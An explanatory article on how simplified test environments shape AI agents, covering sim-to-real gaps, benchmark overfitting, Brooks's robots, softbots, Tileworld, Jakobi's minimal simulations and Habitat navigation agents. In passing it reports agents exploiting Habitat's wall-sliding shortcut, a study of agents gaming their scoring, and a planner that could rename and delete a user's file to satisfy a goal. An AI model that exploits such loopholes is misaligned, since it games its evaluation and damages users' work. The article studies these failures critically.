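# Whether evaluating AI agents in simplified environments makes them rely on the simplifications

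## What it means for an agent to rely on a simplified test

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses an action, sees the result, and repeats this over many steps. Examples include robots that find their way around buildings and language-model programs that repair software, operate websites and answer customers. Before releasing an agent, developers usually test it in a simulator, a sandbox (a sealed-off computer system where mistakes do no harm) or a staged setting with real equipment. These environments are nearly always simpler than the world where the agent will work. In 1987 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a system tested this way comes to depend on the simplifications and needs rebuilding later. Judging that claim requires a careful definition of dependence, because an agent can do well in a test and badly afterwards for other reasons.

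*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the loop inside a current language-model agent. The agent collects an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory, and proposes an action, which a checking step validates. The agent then calls a tool, such as a search engine or a database, and the call changes both the environment and the memory before the next round. A test for an agent therefore needs an environment that responds to what the agent does, while a list of questions is enough to test a question-answering program.

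Faithful test environments are expensive to build and run. Xu counts costly tool calls and environment steps among the main obstacles to training agents by trial and error. Simplifying also makes tests repeatable. If a tool fails at random, two runs of the same agent can give different scores, so the developer cannot tell whether a change to the agent helped. Safety is another reason to simplify, especially where actions have physical effects. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, explain that researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) work mainly in simulators because real data are scarce and the consequences of a bad action can be unbearable.

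### What a test environment can simplify

A simplification is a feature of the test environment that makes it easier or more regular than the setting where the agent will be used. Da and colleagues trace the differences between simulator and reality to four elements of the standard mathematical description of an agent: what it observes, what it can do, how the environment responds, and how it earns reward. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to agents built on language models.

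First, the test simplifies what the agent observes. Every customer in the test writes complete, correctly spelled English, while real customers misspell the airport or write in another language. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's rate of tool-call errors rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool, but then filled in Chinese words where the software accepted only English.

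The test may also simplify what the assistant can do by offering only one tool for booking a flight, while the company's real system has two with nearly the same name, one of them obsolete.

Then there is the response. The test version of the airline's site answers at once and never fails; the real site sometimes times out or returns half a reply. (For a robot the counterpart is physics, where the same push in the same situation moves a real box differently from a simulated one.)

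Finally, scoring can leave things out. The test counts a trip as a success once a ticket exists, but the customer also cares what the ticket cost and how long the assistant took to find it.

Some of these simplifications matter more than others, at least for the 21 models tested in *AgentRobustBench*. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) disturbed 199 single-request tool-use tasks in 22 ways, each linked to a fault report from real software or to a published study. Typos and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Confusing extra tools mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points, temporary tool failures by about 30, and misleading labels about a tool's price or speed by about 40. Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy.

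Two cautions apply to those figures. The price-and-speed category changes the information an agent has for choosing between tools, which is narrower than changing how a test scores success. Zhou and colleagues also made the first tool call fail every time, so the 30-point loss measures the damage when a failure happens. The average loss would be smaller in a working product, where most calls succeed.

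### A gap is not yet reliance

The sim-to-real gap is an agent's score in the test environment minus its score on the same measure in the setting of use:

G = score in test − score in use

An assistant that gets 90% of test bookings right and 75% of real ones has a gap of 15 percentage points, the test score minus the real one. Da and colleagues give this formula and require the evaluator to calibrate the measure and apply it identically in both settings. If the company checks test bookings against a database but judges real ones by customer ratings, the difference between the two scores has no clear meaning.

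An agent relies on a simplification when its success depends on that simplification and the task itself does not require it. No assistant can book a flight on a site that is down all day, so failing there does not show reliance. But if the site times out once and works on the second attempt, the booking is still possible, and an assistant that gives up was relying on a site that never fails. Zhou and colleagues observed something close to this in a test that gave full credit for a correct retry after an error. In 380 of the 808 cases where one small model failed after an error, it made no second call, and it often told the user to try again later.

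Research on image and text classifiers has a similar idea. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "shortcuts" for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks (published sets of test tasks) but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions already judged cancerous. These marks are not needed for diagnosis, and a patient whom no doctor has examined yet would not have them.

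It is tempting to read any large G as evidence of this kind of thing. Image recognition supplies a well-studied warning, though the programs involved only label single pictures and are not agents. For almost a decade researchers had tested such programs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered 10,000 new photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The natural suspicion was that years of tuning had fitted the programs to the old pictures. Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

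drop = effect of tuning to the old pictures + difference between the two sources of pictures + luck of the draw

With a sample of that size, chance could move a score by about one point in either direction. The programs ranked in nearly the same order on both tests, and each point gained on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If the programs had been tuned to the old pictures, later programs would have improved on those pictures and hardly at all on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were simply a little harder.

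They had tried to prevent this by matching the two collections for difficulty, using the share of human annotators who accepted each picture's label. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in this method. Each share came from a small number of people, so it was noisy, and the pool of new candidates probably held more unclear pictures than the original test did. A new picture with a 75% share was therefore more likely than an original picture with the same share to be an unclear one whose share was too high by chance. As a result, matching on these shares let harder pictures into the new collection. After collecting new judgments from 40 annotators per picture and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

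A gap that looked like dependence on familiar pictures came mostly from an error in matching the two tests. A gap between an agent's results in the simplified and real settings can also come from a mismatch between the tests. A small gap doesn't prove that the agent works without the simplification, since the real setting may contain it most of the time.

### Three routes from the test into the agent

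Running a test measures an agent without changing it, so if a simplification ends up built into the agent, it must have got there through how people used the test. This can happen in three ways.

The most ordinary way an agent comes to rely on a simplified test is that developers fix what the test reveals. Xu describes the current practice: run the agent, log everything it does, then search the failures for ways to improve the prompts, the tools or the model itself. This is sensible, and Xu recommends realistic environments for it, but the log can contain only failures the environment can produce. If the test version of the airline's site never times out, no log will show the assistant mishandling a timeout, and no one will write the code for a retry. Developers don't have to intend this reliance. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) warns that when a benchmark has no held-out tasks, developers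 may take shortcuts, intentionally or not, that work only for the tasks in it. At the extreme, a table of stored answers could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

Developers also build several versions and keep the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. It counted 27 variants that Meta tested there privately before releasing Llama 4, under a policy that let some companies try many versions and publish only the best result. Picking the top score partly rewards luck, which disappears on the next test, but it may also favor the version that best suits the test's peculiarities, and that trait persists. D'Amour and colleagues add that selection can go wrong even when the test favors no version. They compared models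 that differed only in the random numbers that started their training. The models had equivalent test scores but behaved differently under conditions that the test left out, so choosing by score alone could not identify the sound one.

The third route is training on the test, or on copies of it. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They read this as overfitting to the Arena, though a general improvement in answering people could also explain the rise. Copies can be hard to spot. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that game their scoring, notes that searches for matching text miss paraphrased test items, and that test content can also enter training through datasets derived from a benchmark. Careful developers now screen for copies. *Scaling Agentic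 Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning.

Screening of that kind finds copied tasks but not copied conditions, which an agent can learn to depend on without ever seeing a test item. Zhou and colleagues have the best evidence of this. They started from a public model trained on about 4,000 clean tool-use examples, none of them among the 199 test tasks. They then trained a comparison agent, one of the same design developed without the simplification, on examples that contained typos, decoy tools and misleading labels. Varying features in this way, so that an agent cannot depend on any one setting of them, is called randomisation. The two agents scored about the same on the clean test, at 63.8% and 64.3%. On the disturbed tasks, the agent with clean training scored 40.4% and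 the comparison agent 46.3%. The comparison agent also coped better with tool failures, which neither agent had met in training.

The clean-trained agent therefore lost about 23 points and the comparison agent about 18. The difference of about 5 points is a fair estimate of the effect of clean training. The other 18 could reflect harder tasks or a dependence that this amount of randomisation failed to remove, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

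### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a team has two versions of its booking assistant, S and R, with the same underlying design. In the test environment, the airline's site never times out, and S books 85% of trips correctly while R books 70%. When the site occasionally times out during each booking, S falls to 40% and R stays at 70%. The team has only the simplified test, so it ships S.

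If every real booking involves a timeout, S has a gap of 45 points and R has a gap of zero. Customers then get an assistant that works 40% of the time when they could have had one that works 70%. S's gap alone could mean that timeouts make the task harder, but R still completes 70% of bookings with timeouts, so a harder task cannot explain why S completes only 40%.

Whether S was the wrong choice depends on how often the simplification holds in use. Call that share p. The expected success rate of S is then

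85p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 45p

which exceeds 70 only when p is above two thirds. With a site that behaves nine times in ten, S succeeds on 80.5% of bookings and is the better product, provided its failures are no more costly than R's. The team may have been lucky. It could not have known, because the simplified test gave it the 85 and the first 70 and nothing else that the sum requires.

### If nobody acted on the result

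Suppose instead that the team had run its test once, after development was over, and done nothing with the score. That would rule out two of the routes, since nobody would use the results to repair the agent or choose between versions. Training is harder to rule out. A published test, unlike a sealed one, can leak into the training data even if the team never runs it. And an agent trained in a clean simulator already depends on clean conditions before it is tested. The test did not cause that reliance, but an equally clean test will not reveal it.

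Statisticians have studied a related problem with holdouts, the data an analyst sets aside to check a result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) attributes the problem to reusing a holdout after acting on what it showed. Before the method proposed there, the only known safe approach was to collect a new holdout each time. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that entrants in prediction competitions often overfit significantly to a test set they use repeatedly, as shown by comparing their scores on it with their scores on an unseen one. *The Ladder* (2015), however, suggests that reuse does little harm when analysts check only whether their latest entry clearly beats the previous best, which may help to explain why Recht and colleagues found so little overfitting in ImageNet.

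Fresh tasks protect against an agent fitting to particular items, but if they run in the same test environment, its simplifications remain, such as the airline site that never times out.

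## Brooks's robots and the dispute over test worlds

Rodney Brooks wanted developers to do without simplified environments altogether. He wrote *Intelligence without Representation* in 1987, while building mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and published it in a journal in 1991. In section 6.1, he tells robot builders to test their machines in the world that people live in. He writes that testing in a simplified world first is disastrous, even if the builders fully intend to move the robot to the real one afterwards.

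### The blocks world

One of the simplified worlds Brooks objected to was the blocks world, which many AI researchers worked on in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It was a real or simulated tabletop holding only plain blocks, and a typical task was to put the red block on top of the green one. A program could describe this whole world by listing which block stood on which, and it could plan by searching through sequences of moves for one that produced the right stack. Vision was easier too, because the blocks' flat, evenly coloured surfaces met in clear straight edges.

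Brooks thought that researchers who worked this way had done the hard part themselves when they decided what to describe. Jordanous (2020) quotes his example of a chair in *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of Brooks's paper of the same name. A program of the time might hold the facts that a person can sit on a chair and can stand on one. From these, it could work out how someone could reach a high shelf, but it couldn't find the chair in a photograph of a cluttered room, which a robot would have to do first.

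The best-known robot of the period was Shakey, at the Stanford Research Institute. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* (1991), Brooks attributes part of its success to its surroundings. Shakey's planner used simple commands and assumed that each would work. The researchers had arranged the environment so carefully that the robot could meet only a few kinds of situation, and in those the commands did work. Brooks also partly credits the commands themselves. Each ran as a tight loop of sensing and acting, which let the robot cope with details missing from its internal model, such as exactly how a large block would slide when pushed. In *Intelligence without Reason*, also from 1991, he notes that Shakey and other early robots worked in mostly static environments.

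### How a simplification spreads

Brooks's argument begins with one part of a robot and extends to the whole robot. Suppose a team tests a delivery robot in his simplified world, where the walls are painted matte, all corners are square, and the only obstacles are coloured blocks.

The programmer who writes the obstacle detector finds that it is enough to treat anything brightly coloured as an obstacle. Nobody has decided to depend on colour, but the room's matte walls give no reflections, so the rule never misfires there and the programmer has no failures to fix.

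Other parts of the robot then come to depend on the detector's output. The detector sends the route planner a list of blocks with exact positions. The planner relies on the list being complete and the blocks staying where they are, because both are true in the test room. Its code doesn't mention paint or colour, but it works only in a room where a detector can produce such a list. The dependence on the test room is now part of the interface, the agreed form in which one module passes information to another.

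Then the robot goes to a real office, with glossy doors, grey chairs and people walking about. Replacing the detector isn't enough, because the best that a detector can report in an office is that something is probably about a metre ahead and may be moving, and the planner can't use that. So the team rewrites the planner, and then the modules that use its routes. Brooks writes that builders in this position realise slowly and painfully that they must rebuild every piece. They may even have to rethink the whole design, because the difficult problems in the office can differ from those in the test room.

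How much of the robot must be rebuilt depends on the interface between the detector and the rest of the system. If a team designs that interface from the start to handle uncertain and incomplete reports, only the detector depends on colour, and the team has to fix only that module. Brooks's prediction of a full rebuild is therefore most plausible for robots designed like Shakey, with a planner that treats an internal model of the world as accurate.

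### Robots debugged in occupied offices

Brooks instead divided his own robots' control systems into layers, each of which handled a whole activity, from sensors to motors. On his first robot, the lowest layer kept the machine from hitting things, the next made it wander about, and the third made it head for distant places. The layers ran at the same time with no central program controlling them, although a higher layer could override some of the signals in a lower one.

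Brooks and his colleagues tested each layer in the laboratory and offices at MIT before adding another. People walked past the robots, stood and watched them, or deliberately tried to confuse them. Once the lowest layer worked reliably, the team stopped changing it. If adding a second layer caused trouble, the fault had to lie in the new layer or in its interaction with the old one, and the team changed only the new one. Another of the group's robots, Herbert, collected drink cans in the MIT laboratories. According to Jordanous, its surroundings kept changing, especially when visitors came to see the robots. Herbert used infrared and laser sensors to follow walls, get through doors and avoid obstacles.

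Real sensors are one of the best reasons for working like this. Brooks reports that Connell, a member of the MIT group, found that his robot's compass gave a different north in different parts of its territory. The reading at any one spot stayed the same over time, but nobody could predict it without taking a compass there. A simulator that adds random error to a perfect compass doesn't reproduce this problem, because averaging repeated readings can remove random error but not an error that stays the same at each spot.

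Brooks responded by defining what a robot should do in terms of its sensor readings. For example, approaching a charging socket means that the socket appears in every camera frame and never gets smaller between frames. To check the program, an engineer considers all the situations that could have produced the current readings and confirms that the robot's next action leads to permitted readings in each one. The robot never has to calculate how uncertain it is.

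In *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks still allows builders to simplify the robot, as long as they don't simplify the world it operates in. He accepts a machine that can only avoid obstacles, provided it avoids them in a real office, and he points out that evolution also began with simple creatures.

Brooks also used simulation. His team had run at most three layers on a physical robot, but six in simulation. He gave these numbers while discussing how many layers the design could support before their interactions became too complicated. The simulated layers are relevant to that question, but they are not evidence that a six-layer robot could travel down a real corridor, and Brooks didn't present them as such. The numbers also give some idea of how limiting his rule was, since the physical robots lagged well behind what the group could try on a computer.

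### What the argument rests on

The MIT robots are good evidence that builders can skip the simplified world, because they ran among people who had no reason to make things easy for them. They don't show what would have happened if the robots had been developed in a simplified world first. To find out, someone would have had to develop and test a robot of the same design among painted walls and blocks, then move it to the offices and count the modules that needed replacing, and Brooks reports no such comparison.

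Brooks drew on considerable experience when he claimed that the dependence develops unnoticed, spreads through the interfaces and forces a full rebuild. Jordanous notes that Brooks published on planning, model-based representation and symbolic reasoning in the early 1980s, so he knew first-hand the methods he was attacking. After about five years of building robots, he reported that a choice in any part of the machine, such as the type of sensor, had major effects on the other parts. That supports the idea that assumptions spread between modules, but it doesn't show how often they do or how many modules a team would have to rebuild.

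A proposal from the same period could have supplied the missing number. It appears in *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop* (Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1991), which published the contributions to a June 1990 workshop on tests for agents at NASA's Ames Research Center, where Brooks spoke. Jaime Carbonell, Tom Mitchell and Allen Newell suggested that evaluators time a program and its developer together, from when the pair receives a new task until the program does it by itself, including the time the developer spends modifying the program. This would measure how many hours it takes to adapt a robot from a painted room to an office. Brooks's claim would then be a prediction that adapting the robot takes nearly as long as building a new one.

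### Etzioni's reply: software is a real environment

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, did not share Brooks's assumption that the real world meant the physical one. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for researchers who want to study complete agents in real environments. He proposed that operating systems and databases are real environments too.

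In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks wanted his robots to work in worlds that already exist for some other purpose, rather than in worlds built specially for them. A university's computer network meets Brooks's own standard, while Shakey's carefully arranged surroundings did not.

Etzioni also had practical reasons for favouring software agents, which take less money, effort and expertise to build and experiment with. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994), in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, add that other researchers can more easily copy a program and repeat the experiment. Etzioni thought that Brooks's robots drew researchers towards the mechanics of perception and movement, which could leave less time for problems such as planning. The developer of a software agent can work on those problems without first cleaning up noisy sonar echoes.

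His example was a "softbot", or software robot, that worked in the UNIX operating system. Etzioni and colleagues called it Rodney and noted that, unlike a "Brooksian Creature", a softbot pursues explicit goals. A user could ask Rodney to wait until midnight and then compress every file over 10 megabytes that nobody had changed for more than a week. Rodney used UNIX commands both to act, such as by renaming a file, and to gather information, such as by listing the files in a directory.

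The blocks-world method of describing everything in advance was useless here. No agent can have a complete list of the files on every machine it can reach, and its information goes out of date as people log in, rename files and delete them. Etzioni and colleagues therefore let a statement be true, false or unknown. They also made Rodney mix planning with acting, so it could begin a plan, run a command to get information it needed, and use the result to continue planning.

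Etzioni and colleagues also had to word goals carefully. Suppose a user wants Rodney to find the file named "core-dump" and delete it. A planner that only tries to ensure that some file has this name could rename the paper the user is writing to "core-dump" and then delete it. In the blocks world, a planner is supposed to rearrange things until they fit the description. The researchers added a separate kind of goal for facts that the softbot should find out without changing them.

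That example supports Etzioni well, because an environment with real files and no robot exposed a flaw in the standard way of stating goals.

Brooks's warning still applies, though. The software agent Rodney gets an exact answer when it lists a directory, but a robot looking at a shelf does not. Exact listings are a normal part of the environment for an agent that will always work in UNIX, but they would be a simplification if someone put the same planner into a robot. The same feature can therefore be harmless or dangerous depending on where the agent will be used. Etzioni's group avoided the problem by staying in software. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a successor to Rodney that used electronic mail, file transfer and the search services of the early Internet.

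A software environment is also real only while other people are using it. A developer who tests a softbot on a private copy of UNIX, where no one else logs in or renames anything, is using a simplified environment, like the painted rooms in which robots were tested.

### The quarrel over Tileworld

*AI Magazine* published Etzioni's reply in Vol. 14, No. 4 (1993), directly followed by an article by Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen on test beds and controlled experiments in agent design. The three disagreed about how much researchers can learn from simple test worlds, including Pollack's own.

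In *Introducing The Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) describe a simulated robot in an environment that changes unpredictably. The robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes on a small grid, while holes appear and disappear. Experimenters can adjust both the grid and the robot, for example by making the world change faster or making the robot stop more often to reconsider its plans. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy for deciding what to think about, and when, depends largely on the kind of environment the agent is in.

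Pollack defends Tileworld on the grounds that it lets experimenters control the conditions. To learn how the speed of change affects the value of rethinking a plan, an experimenter has to vary either the speed or the amount of rethinking and hold everything else constant, which isn't possible in an occupied office. If a robot does worse with a new program on Tuesday than with the old one on Monday, the new program may be worse, or the corridor may have been busier. This argument doesn't imply that a Tileworld agent could work in an office.

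Brooks named Pollack and Ringuette's work as an example of research in simulated worlds, and wrote that people who do such research are usually not even aware that sensing is uncertain. A short string of bits can describe the complete state of a simulated world, but no sensor could produce such a description of a living room.

Hanks made a more exact criticism, which Cohen (1995) quotes at length in *Ecological Validity*, a section of his textbook on experimental methods. Hanks pointed out that the agents in two Tileworld experiments have at most four basic actions and never have to reason about indirect effects. They get complete, perfect information without effort, and their goals all have the same form and hardly interfere with each other. He concluded that the planning method is feasible only because the test world is so simple, which means the agents' design relies on these simplifications.

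Hanks didn't dismiss such experiments, but he wanted the people who study one aspect of the world in isolation to explain why their results should still hold once the other simplifications are gone. Suppose Tileworld experiments showed that an agent in a fast-changing world should reconsider its plans often. Reconsidering takes a Tileworld agent only some thinking time, because it always knows where everything is. A physical robot would have to look around again each time with slow and unreliable sensors, so frequent reconsideration might do more harm than good. The advice would have depended on the agent having information without needing to sense it, although the experiment was about speed of change.

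Cohen shared Hanks's worry but still believed in experiments. He compared the problem to one in psychology, where Ulric Neisser had criticized studies that flash an image at an isolated person for a fraction of a second. Neisser wrote that such displays might reveal something about the mechanisms of vision, but that their relevance to ordinary seeing was far from clear. Psychologists use the term "ecological validity" for how well an experiment's results apply to people's behavior in the real world. Cohen denied that AI programs are too complex for controlled experiments, since researchers in biology and psychology run such experiments on equally complex systems. He thought the best protection against irrelevant results was to start from a question that other researchers also want answered.

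That is sensible advice for choosing an experiment, but Hanks can't use it to determine whether a given result carries over. A removal test, which runs the same agent on the same tasks with one simplification taken away, comes closer to answering that question. In Tileworld, an experimenter could delay the agent's information or make some of it false, and see whether the same strategy still does best. Because the world is adjustable, this would take fairly little effort.

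David Chapman, who also contributed to the NASA workshop, makes a different complaint in the notes that Drummond and colleagues collected: toy worlds are too hard because they are too simple. Researchers who wanted more realism often added random variation to a simulated world. Chapman replied that most real uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and that beneath it is a great deal of structure that sensible agents use. A robot can learn to avoid a corridor that people block every day at noon on their way to lunch, but it can't learn such a pattern if a simulator blocks corridors at random.

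This suggests an error opposite to the one that worried Brooks. An agent that makes good use of real regularities may score lower in the simplified test than in real use, giving it a negative sim-to-real gap. A team that chose agents by test score would reject it. Chapman based his view on Pengi and Sonja, two programs he had helped create, which operated in video game worlds. He admitted that without a wide comparison across different settings, nobody could say for certain which features of those games the programs exploited.

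### Jakobi's minimal simulations

If agents come to depend on whatever is reliable, the designer of a simulator can influence what they depend on by choosing what is reliable. Nick Jakobi, a doctoral student at the University of Sussex, therefore proposed in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997) to make every feature of the simulator unreliable except the few that the robot ought to use.

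He worked on robot controllers that are evolved rather than programmed by hand. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random neural networks, tests each one on the task, and breeds the next generation from the better ones with small random changes. A single run needs hundreds of thousands of tests, which is very slow on real robots. One experiment took 65 hours to evolve a controller that only drove around without bumping into things.

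Simulation is faster, but controllers can come to rely on features that the real world lacks, as Jakobi himself had found. In 1995 he and two colleagues put more noise into a simulator than real sensors produce. They evolved controllers that used the extra noise to score well, but these controllers "failed miserably" on the real robot. This is more specific evidence of reliance than Brooks offered, because it identifies the simulator feature that the controllers used.

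Jakobi's method has three steps. The designer first lists the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are sufficient for the behaviour, which Jakobi calls the base set, and models those. The rest of the simulator exists only because the program has to return some value when the robot senses something outside the base set.

Next, the designer changes the filler at random between trials. The changes must be large enough that a controller which uses the filler can't do well every time. Finally, the designer slightly varies the modelled interactions. A controller that succeeds in many of these versions of the model should tolerate the difference between the model and reality. If this variation is too great, no good controller evolves.

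Jakobi drew new values at the start of each trial because noise that is present in the same way throughout every trial is itself a regular feature, and the 1995 controllers had evolved to use such noise. He scored each controller on its average over several trials.

### A maze without a junction

Jakobi tried the method on the Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. The robot drives along a corridor and passes a light on its left or right. At the T-junction at the end, it has to turn towards the side the light was on, so it needs some form of memory.

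Jakobi's simulator contained no T-junction. The Khepera's sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so almost everywhere in the maze the robot senses the same things as in an endless straight corridor. Jakobi modelled such a corridor with two small tables of numbers and about 300 lines of code. When the simulated robot had gone far enough, the program turned it by 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of a second corridor. It then had a wall in front and open space on both sides, as it would at a real junction, but it also had a solid wall behind it where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi made the readings from that wall worthless by setting them to their maximum in some trials and making them low or completely random in others.

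He also varied the corridor width between 13 and 23 centimetres, along with the robot's starting angle, the length of the lit stretch and the distance to the junction. The wheels and sensors behaved a little differently in each trial. Evolution took about four hours on a workstation, whereas the same number of tests on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi then loaded one evolved network into a real Khepera, which turned the correct way in all 60 trials. Twenty of these took place in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

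### The triangle and the disco lights

His other experiment is more directly relevant to Brooks's rule because Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had already evolved controllers for the same task on a real machine in 1994. The machine, also at Sussex, was a camera hanging from an overhead frame that moved it around a black-walled arena as if it were a small wheeled robot. The task was to approach a white paper triangle rather than the white square beside it.

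After about 36 hours of evolution in the real arena, the controllers succeeded roughly 80% of the time, but only in suitable lighting. They failed if someone opened the blinds during the day. The researchers then hung up lamps that switched on and off at different rates, and the controllers failed completely.

They were developed without a simulator, yet they relied on a regularity of the place where they were tested. Real places have regularities too, such as steady lighting. Testing in offices protected Brooks's robots from this problem because they were going to work in those same offices. A developer who tests robots in one real building and sells them for use in another runs the same kind of risk as the owner of a painted room.

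Jakobi set out to evolve a controller that could do the task under the disco lights. Their flicker makes brightness a poor guide to what a point in the camera image shows, but a few limits nearly always hold. On a scale from 0 to 15, a point on a black wall has a brightness of 0 to 13, and a point on a white shape has 14 or 15. Jakobi modelled those limits and the robot's movement, and let points on the floor or ceiling take any value.

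At the start of each trial, the simulator set the brightness values to flicker over time, change as the robot turned, or stay constant, always within the limits. Jakobi also tilted the simulated camera's view by a random amount and moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 centimetres, because the mirror in front of the real camera was warped and slightly out of position.

Nearly 6,000 generations took 12 hours on a workstation. Jakobi ran one of the resulting networks on the real robot 200 times under the full disco lights, and it reached the triangle 195 times. The robot turned on the spot, sped up when the square came into view, and headed for the triangle once it appeared. In three of the five failures the robot ran out of time, in another Jakobi's body was blocking the light, and he couldn't explain the fifth.

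These 195 successes also show that the task was possible under flickering light, so the 1994 controllers can't have failed there because the lamps made it impossible.

It is less certain how much of Jakobi's success came from randomisation. He first tried the type of network and the genetic algorithm from the 1994 work, but repeated runs in his simulator produced no reliable controller. He then replaced both, so the new design may explain part of his success. He also does not report a controller evolved in the same simulator without randomisation, which would have been the right comparison. Still, he showed that a crude simulator can produce a dependable robot, which is enough to refute the claim that testing in a simplified world first is always disastrous.

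### What the designer must know in advance

Jakobi could keep his simulators simple because he already knew a lot about the tasks. Before writing any code for the maze, he had to recognize that a robot could get through it by sensing only straight corridor walls. A designer who leaves out something essential will get no working controller, or will have to add it and start again.

The designer must also recognise every feature that is true only of the simulator, because a feature can't be randomised until someone notices it. Jakobi considers this the hardest part of making such features unreliable, since most of them get in by accident. He gives the example of a sensor that returns some value between 0 and 13. The program has to return a particular number, and if it always returned 7, a controller could come to depend on the 7. The simulated navigation agents that later slid along walls had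 come to depend on a feature of this sort.

Finally, the designer needs a rough idea of how inaccurate the model is, because the random variation has to be wide enough to cover the error. Jakobi could set the limit for a black wall at 13 only because someone knew how the real walls looked to the camera under the real lamps. His method reduces real-world testing, but the designer still needs firsthand knowledge of the real environment.

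Evolution on a real robot can exploit anything in the environment, including features that no designer has thought of. Jakobi accepts that these are lost in a minimal simulation. Some would be accidents, such as steady lighting, but others might be the useful structure that Chapman wanted agents to find.

Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff had argued in 1996 that simulators for more complicated robots would run so slowly, or take so long to design, that they would save no time. Jakobi answered that the effort depends on the interactions on the designer's list, not on how complicated the robot or its behaviour is. A maze with many junctions, and a light for each, needs the same corridor model as a maze with one junction. He conceded that it was too early to know whether future robots would manage with such simple interactions. It is hard to imagine which few interactions would be on the list for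 an assistant that talks to customers.

Researchers in deep learning later used the same idea under the name domain randomisation. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a vision network entirely on simulated pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Two years later OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube in simulations whose physical properties varied over increasingly wide ranges. Zhou and colleagues applied the principle to language-model agents. Their comparison agent handled tool failures better, which suggests that randomisation can sometimes help even with a feature the designer didn't vary.

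## Simulated navigation agents that slid along walls

Researchers use the Habitat simulator to train and test navigation agents in three-dimensional scans of real buildings. By default, an agent that walks into a wall in Habitat slides along it. This is the kind of feature that worried Jakobi, because it exists only in the simulator and is easy to overlook.

Suppose a robot touching a wall tries to step 25 centimetres forward, at an angle of 30 degrees into the wall. A real robot with a bump sensor would stay where it is. The Habitat simulator moves the robot about 22 centimetres along the wall, to the point on the open floor nearest to where the step would have ended. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, explain that this sliding makes steering smooth for human users, and that many game engines and other simulators work the same way.

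The agents in Habitat learned by trial and error, guided by rewards, and sliding gave them a shortcut. An agent could head straight for a goal behind a corner, hit the wall and slide along it until it got around. Habitat's scoring made such routes look even better because it measured each step as a straight line between the robot's start and end positions, even if that line ran through the wall. A route could therefore be scored as shorter than any possible route through the building.

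### Nine agents in a copied room

Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent that performs best in simulation also performs best on a robot. They used PointGoal navigation, a task in which an agent receives the direction and distance of a goal and has to reach it through rooms it has never seen. The agent can turn, move forward or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal.

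The team arranged tall cardboard boxes in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres in three different layouts, scanned each layout and loaded the scans into Habitat. They tested nine agents, which differed in their sensors (a colour camera, a depth camera, or depth estimated from colour pictures) and in the simulator settings used to train them. Each agent drove a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot and its simulated counterpart along the same five routes in each layout, three times per route. That came to 405 runs in the real room, which took about 40 hours, and 405 in the simulated copy.

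To compare the two sets of results, Kadian and colleagues defined the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. If agent i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the agents, then

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

SRCC is the ordinary correlation between the agents' scores in simulation and their scores on the robot. A value near 1 means that an agent that does better in simulation also does better on the robot, and a value near 0 means that the simulated scores don't help predict the real ones. SRCC can be high even when the sim-to-real gap is large. If three agents score 90, 80 and 70% in simulation and 50, 40 and 30% in reality, each has a gap of 40 percentage points, but the SRCC is 1. A developer could still use that simulator to choose the best agent, though not to predict how often it will succeed.

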